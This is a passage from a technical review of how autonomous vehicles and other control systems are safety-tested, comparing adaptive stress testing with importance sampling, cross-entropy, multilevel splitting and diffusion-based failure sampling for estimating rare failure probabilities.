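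Models learned from recorded traffic can correct many of the errors described above, including the assumption that a person's movements are independent from one moment to the next. They are least reliable for the extreme events that matter most in AST, because recordings contain few of them. Suppose 99% of pedestrians have accelerations with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 1% are distracted and have a standard deviation of 0.5. An acceleration of at least 0.5 in either direction then occurs about once in 315 draws. A single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 would describe most of the recordings well, but it would predict such an acceleration only once in 1.7 million draws. Accident data can help, as they do in the traffic simulator TeraSim.

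Testers can also check how much their results depend on the disturbance model. If they have saved the disturbances, they can recalculate the likelihood of every failure under other plausible spreads and correlations without running the simulator again. A failure that ranks near the top under all of them deserves attention first. This check only reorders failures the search has already found, so testers should also repeat the search under at least one quite different model.

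Stroeve recommends that the models used to approve a system differ from those that guided its design. Developers who repeatedly adjust a system to do well in one simulation may also adapt it to that simulation's errors. An AST search that uses the same disturbance model would be unlikely to expose those errors.

Replaying a failure in a more detailed simulator or on a test track checks whether the system behaves as the first simulation predicted. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) did this with a real automated car and a pedestrian dummy, using a different search method from AST. The car turned right at a junction while the dummy crossed, stopped and moved on. The tests varied when the dummy started, how far it went before stopping and how long it stopped. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track,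 and one run ended in a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

More than a third of the simulated failures therefore didn't reappear, although the simulator contained a detailed copy of the test site. A track test is worth its cost when a failure would lead to an expensive redesign. It can confirm that the car hits a pedestrian who hesitates at the wrong moment, but correcting the disturbance model requires observing how often real pedestrians do that.

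## From the likeliest failure to the probability of failure

Even with a perfect disturbance model, a tester who has found the most likely failure doesn't know how often the system fails. Developers and regulators may want to know the most likely path to failure, the kinds of failure that exist, and the share of runs that end in failure. AST searches for the most likely path, and adding a reward for finding dissimilar failures gives some idea of the kinds. The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all failing paths, and an AST search never visits most of them.

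### Adding up the failing paths

Koren and colleagues say one reason to seek the likeliest failure is that it "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures". The bound holds for each failing path, but not for the overall probability of failure. In the example of a pedestrian who walks near a car for three steps, the two paths that end in a collision have likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.009, so the share of runs that end in a collision is 0.019, nearly twice the bound.

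Longer runs widen the gap between the probability of failure and the likelihood of the most likely failure. If the same pedestrian walks near the car for 100 steps, the most likely failure is still two steps toward the car at the very start, with a likelihood of 0.01. But the two steps can now begin at any of 99 points, so the probability of a collision is about 60%.

The probability of any failing path is a lower bound on the probability of failure, since the system fails at least as often as that path occurs. This holds even if the search missed the most likely failing path. To get an upper bound, the tester would have to multiply the likelihood of the most likely failing path by the number of failing paths, which may be in the trillions. Neither calculation works with continuous disturbances, because the likelihood is then a density and each path has probability zero.

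Many unlikely paths can also be more probable together than the most likely one. Suppose an oncoming driver swerves into the car once in 100,000 encounters. The car also hits a pedestrian if its sensor misreads the distance in any six of twenty readings, and each such path has a likelihood of one in a hundred million. AST would report the swerve, which is a thousand times as likely as any single sensor path. But there are 38,760 ways to choose six readings out of twenty, so the sensor paths together are nearly forty times as probable as the swerve, and preventing the swerve would remove less than 3% of the collisions.

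### A search that finds nothing

If N independent runs of direct Monte Carlo all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/N, because a system with a higher failure probability would pass all N runs less than 5% of the time. Warner and colleagues ran their automated truck 2,000 times without a failure, which puts the probability below 0.15%, or about one in 670, for that scenario and disturbance model. This bound is modest for a safety case, but the tester can state it exactly and can lower it tenfold with ten times as many runs, if they all pass.

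An AST search that finds no failure puts no bound on the probability of failure, however long it ran. The agent chooses each run based on earlier results, so the runs aren't independent draws from the disturbance model. It may also have settled on disturbances that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the tuning runs by Warner and colleagues, the agent caused few collisions when the learning rate was too low or too high. A tester who hasn't yet seen a failure can't tell that the rate is wrong.

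One remedy is to reserve some of the runs for direct sampling. Only 300 such runs, all passing, are needed to put the failure probability below 1%, and this bound doesn't depend on how well the agent was tuned.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* can estimate a small failure probability from fewer runs. The tester draws paths from a *proposal*, a distribution q chosen to produce many failures, instead of from the disturbance model's distribution p. The estimate from N paths is

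(1/N) × the sum of p(path) / q(path) over the paths that fail.

The ratio p/q is the path's *weight*. If the proposal makes a path ten times as common as it normally is, each occurrence counts for a tenth. The tester doesn't need a mathematical model of the system to calculate the weight, because the probabilities of the system's own responses appear in both p and q and cancel, leaving only those of the disturbances. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the proposal can produce every failing path that has positive probability under p.

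The ideal proposal is the distribution of paths given that a failure occurs. In the three-step example, it would draw the path with likelihood 0.01 in 10 runs out of 19 and the path with likelihood 0.009 in the other 9. The weights are 0.01 / (10/19) and 0.009 / (9/19), which both equal 0.019, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal because it depends on the probability that the tester wants to estimate, but practical methods try to approximate it.

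An agent that settles on one path is a bad proposal. In the example, a perfectly trained AST agent would produce the most likely collision every time. Each run would have a weight of 0.01, so the estimate would be 0.01 however many runs were made. That is too low by almost half, yet the estimated standard error would be zero because every run gives the same value.

A little exploration makes the estimate correct on average but not reliable. Suppose the agent takes the other collision path in 1% of runs, giving that path a weight of 0.9. In a batch of 50 runs, the path is absent 60% of the time, and the estimate is 0.0101. If the path appears once, the estimate rises to 0.028. Mixing the agent with direct sampling hardly helps either. If half of the runs come from the agent and half from the disturbance model, the tester needs only about 4% fewer runs than with direct Monte Carlo alone, because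 the second collision path is now even harder to find.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that such underestimates are dangerous because the usual diagnostics may not detect them. They instead estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. A neural network learns the region of disturbances that cause failure, and the method samples so as to cover all of it. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), assumes that if some disturbances cause a failure, larger ones in the same direction do too. This doesn't always hold in traffic, where a pedestrian who walks a little faster may step in front of the car, but one who walks much faster may already be across.

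### Fitting the proposal to the failures

The *cross-entropy method* starts with a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians. The tester draws a batch of runs, keeps the failures (or the most dangerous runs, if none has failed yet), and refits the distribution to make those runs more probable. Weights correct for the distribution used to draw each run. After several rounds, the fitted distribution becomes the proposal.

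In the pedestrian example, the family might have only one parameter, the probability of stepping toward the car, which stays the same at every step. The best fit raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.81. A collision then occurs in 78% of runs, and the estimate needs only about a fortieth as many runs as direct Monte Carlo for the same precision. But a family this simple can't represent very different kinds of failure.

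*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) makes the proposal depend on the simulator's state. At each step, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next disturbance, much as a deep reinforcement learning agent does in AST. The training objective penalizes the network for giving a low probability to any failing path that would occur in practice, whereas AST rewards the most likely failure.

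To get examples of failures for training, the program keeps a set of runs and repeatedly proposes replacements drawn from the current network. It always accepts a replacement that has a higher weight than the old run, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. Near misses count partly as failures, so the set can shift toward failures before it contains an actual one.

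The table shows the average size of the error in the estimate, as a percentage of the true failure probability, over ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The policy-gradient method is an earlier attempt to train a reinforcement learning agent as a proposal.

| System | Failure probability | Direct Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 1.96 × 10^−5 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
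| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.90 × 10^−5 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10^−5 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10^−5 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The pendulum example shows how a bad proposal can mislead a tester. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. The method's estimates of the failure probability were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the procedure would have falsely reassured the tester. The policy-gradient estimates for the two aircraft systems were on average 91% too low.

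The "true" probabilities come from ten million direct runs. These would contain only about 200 pendulum failures, so the pendulum's "true" probability is uncertain by about 7%. The experiment therefore can't confirm an error as small as 6%, but the differences between the methods are much larger. Like the deep learning agents in AST, this method needs to read the simulator's state and set the disturbances, so it wouldn't have worked on the ACAS X binary.

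If a test has only a few settings, chosen once at the start, a tester can instead fit a statistical model that predicts which settings cause failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses such a model to choose the tests and the weights, but its fixed set of points may not scale to many dimensions.

### Multilevel splitting on a commercial driver-assistance system

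*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. A probability of one in 10,000 is the product of four probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The tester draws a batch of runs from the disturbance model and ranks them by a safety measure, such as the shortest time to collision. The tester then replaces the safest runs with copies of the more dangerous ones and changes the copies at random, keeping them consistent with the disturbance model and at least as dangerous as the cutoff. The tester repeats this with stricter cutoffs until the runs are failures. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the shares of runs that passed each cutoff.

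Splitting's advantage over direct Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. If p is the failure probability, the relative variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/p with direct Monte Carlo, but only with the logarithm of 1/p with splitting.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. They simulated runs of up to ten seconds on a motorway with five other vehicles, in varying weather, and counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. They estimated that this happened about once in 10,000 runs, or once in 1,250 miles.

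At that threshold, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with the same number of direct runs. For events more common than about one in a thousand, direct Monte Carlo worked better. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the dangerous runs and used it as an importance sampling proposal, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold, even counting the runs spent on splitting. Their reference value came from 160,000 direct runs. At one failure in 10,000, that is only about 16 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 25%.

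The rate of one failure in 1,250 miles applies only to this motorway, traffic model and range of weather. The simulator also had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use to detect vehicles ahead, so some of the crashes might not happen in real cars.

The failures in the same runs also fell into four groups, according to whether there was bright sun or rain and whether the vehicles were travelling at similar or different speeds. The median rain failure was twice as likely as the median sun failure. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly gave the position of the car ahead a large uncertainty. The planning software didn't allow for that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Tests of either program alone would have missed the fault.

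Splitting can still miss kinds of failure that don't appear among its samples. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* lists it, along with the cross-entropy method, among the methods that can underestimate the probability of failure without warning. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels with gradual ones and uses the slope of the safety measure to move runs toward failure. This requires a simulator that can calculate the slope, or a second model that approximates it.

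### Diffusion models and the kinds of failure

*Diffusion models*, which many image generators use, learn to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing a little noise at a time. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained one to produce sequences of disturbances that cause failure. Their method, DiFS, first trains the model on ordinary disturbances. It then uses the model to generate sequences meant to leave a smaller safety margin than before, simulates them, keeps the most dangerous ones, and trains the model on those. It repeats this until enough runs fail.

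They compared DiFS with AST and with a cross-entropy method that used two Gaussians, giving all three the same number of simulations. For each system, they also collected 1,000 real failures by direct Monte Carlo. For a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion runs, which would have taken 520 days on a single processor core. *Coverage* is the share of these real failures with a generated failure nearby.

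| System and method | Runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander, AST | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander, cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, AST caused failures more often than DiFS did, but its failures resembled almost none of those that occur in practice. Low coverage is expected of a method built to find one path, so this isn't a fair test of AST's own aim. But it is strong evidence against using a set of AST failures as a sample of the ways a system fails. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, by researchers outside the group that developed AST, also criticizes reinforcement learning searches for exploiting known failures too much and covering too little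 of the rest.

DiFS doesn't estimate how often a system fails, either. To estimate that probability by importance sampling, a tester who has a thousand typical failures still needs the density that the diffusion model gave to each of them. The published algorithm also trains on its own earlier samples without correcting for how it drew them, so its output may overrepresent one kind of failure.

A later version produces failures for any starting situation. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) tested it on a car with errors in its sensor readings crossing a junction while one other vehicle approached from the south, north, west or east. They trained a separate model for each direction.

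| Other vehicle comes from | Failure rate, direct Monte Carlo | Failure rate, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0% | 80% | none |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 78% | 38% |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 1.3% | 90% | 48% |

The case from the south is the most impressive, since direct Monte Carlo needed 707 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions there and the cross-entropy method found none. From the north, where collisions are most common, 90 hours of training produced a diffusion model that generated collisions only about six times as often as direct sampling. A tester who expects failures about once in a thousand runs may as well sample directly.

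All these methods can find only the kinds of failure that occur in the scenario they are given. Parashar and Fan point out that most searches assume a fixed template, such as one vehicle braking in front of another, and vary only its numerical values. Searching a junction scenario more thoroughly therefore doesn't show how the car behaves in a roadworks zone.

### The truck that passed 2,000 random tests

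Warner and colleagues used AST and DiFS to test truck software that chooses its path according to a hierarchy of rules and has separate safety overrides. The software's developer, Torc Robotics, funded the work, and three Torc employees are co-authors.

| Method | Runs | Time | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 26.2 hours | 0% | no collisions |
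| AST, after training | 300 | 5.5 hours | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| DiFS, after training | 300 | 3.9 hours | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Training each method took 1,000 further runs, which lasted 8.9 hours for AST and 13 hours for DiFS. Both are clearly worth the time for a developer who has seen no failures.

The 94.6% and 3.1% figures are both rates under deliberately chosen sensor errors, so neither estimates how often the truck would crash. Although the study has "importance sampling" in its title, it doesn't calculate the weights needed to turn these collisions into a failure probability. Only the 2,000 direct runs give any information about frequency.

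The DiFS collisions had about the same average likelihood as ordinary random runs, yet 2,000 random runs contained no collision. This can happen because a single failing path can be as likely as a typical safe one, even though failing paths make up a tiny share of all paths. Similarly, a winning lottery number is as likely as any other number, but winning is rare because so few numbers win. The comparison of likelihoods is rough, since runs with a collision end early and their likelihoods cover fewer steps.

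The disturbance model is a safety specification, not a description of a real sensor. The error in the other vehicle's position along the road has a standard deviation of one metre plus 2% of the distance, or two metres at a distance of 50 metres. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor meeting this requirement should make the truck at least as safe as the simulation suggests. Their argument covers the size of the errors but not persistent faults, whose probability a model with independent errors greatly underestimates.

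Nine of the 300 DiFS runs ended in a collision, and ten more were near misses, with less than 1.5 seconds to collision. In four of the collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared to avoid the crash, which is beyond its ability. Warner and colleagues count the other five as planner failures. Those five may be more useful to an engineer than hundreds of similar AST collisions.

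To learn what the AST collisions had in common, the researchers used *principal component analysis*, which looks for the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. The error sequences from 300 collisions fell into three groups. For each group, the researchers reconstructed a typical sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried, so developers can use them as compact tests after each change to the software.

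Their interpretation of the patterns is less convincing. They conclude that errors along the road matter more than sideways errors, because errors along the road varied a lot between collisions while sideways errors followed one consistent pattern. The opposite conclusion seems more natural, since a sideways error that is required for a collision will look much the same in every collision, while errors that matter little can vary. They also note that an error to the left is necessary to cause the collision. The study leaves open whether the failures would occur on a real truck.

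### Dense reinforcement learning as a risk estimator

Feng and colleagues used their method, which trains only on critical moments, mainly to build an importance sampling proposal for traffic. Nearly all the time, the surrounding vehicles drive as recorded human drivers do. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. At steps where the traffic drives naturally, p and q are equal, so the weight doesn't change. This keeps the weights from becoming wildly uneven over a long drive, the usual problem with importance sampling over many steps.

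The network's reward is zero for a run without a crash, and a crash brings a penalty that grows with the crash's weight. A crash has a large weight if the traffic produces it less often than it should, so the penalty trains the network to make such crashes more common. When the network trained on runs it had generated itself, the crash rate rose during training, which looked like success, but the resulting estimate of risk was too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this by generating the training runs with a fixed policy.

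The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
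| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The best evidence that the estimates are right comes from the 400-metre highway, where Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million tests in natural traffic. Crashes occurred about once in 6.3 million of those tests. The trained traffic caused a crash about once in 310 tests, but after weighting, its crash rate matched the natural rate within the precision of the experiment, which was limited because the natural-traffic tests included only about 37 crashes.

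The track tests are more striking but harder to check. A real Lincoln car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on an empty track and reacted to virtual traffic. The figure of 25 million drives is calculated from the estimated crash rate, since nobody drove the car that many times for comparison. The track tests, only 156 in all, may also have missed a rare kind of crash with a large weight, and the error calculated from the other crashes wouldn't show that. The method covers the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather, pedestrians or faults in the car's perception.

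*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the method toward adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that a learning system can actively expose failures. It uses a map of risk around the vehicle to give the learner a signal at every step.

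### Repairing a system and approving it

A developer who wants to repair a system needs an example that shows what went wrong. Knowing that the truck fails once in a million merges wouldn't help them decide what to change, and the number would be out of date after the next repair. If the disturbance model turns out to be wrong, a failure found by AST is still a failure in that simulator, whereas an estimate of risk is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. Norden and colleagues argue for estimation, but they accept that an unrealistic traffic model would bias their own figures and that the dangerous scenarios would still be useful.

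Tsinghua University quotes Feng as saying that manufacturers, governments and third parties such as insurers will decide whether automated vehicles are ready for large-scale use. To approve a system, they have to compare it with human drivers or with its predecessor, and the likeliest failure isn't enough for that comparison. An update might lower the likelihood of the likeliest failure from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and still raise the probability of failure a hundredfold if the old version had one failing path and the new one has 10,000 equally likely ones.

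Estimating the probability of failure can also help developers choose what to repair. Sinha and colleagues argue that when a system operates in an open environment such as a city, knowing the overall frequency of failures and the relative likelihood of each kind is more informative than knowing only that failures exist. AST already ranks failures, which partly addresses this criticism, but it ranks single paths, and a developer with time for one repair should choose the kind of failure with the highest total probability. Lee and colleagues searched a compiled program by controlling only its random seeds, so Norden and colleagues are mistaken when they object that searches for the most likely failure need a white-box model of the system.

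While a system still has many faults, each failure that AST finds is worth fixing, and estimating the failure rate precisely would be wasted effort. Once the developers have settled on the version they want approved, they need that estimate, and they should test the estimator before relying on it. One way is to try it first on a milder event, such as a time to collision below one second, whose probability direct Monte Carlo can measure accurately. An estimator that is wrong about the milder event is unlikely to be accurate for crashes.
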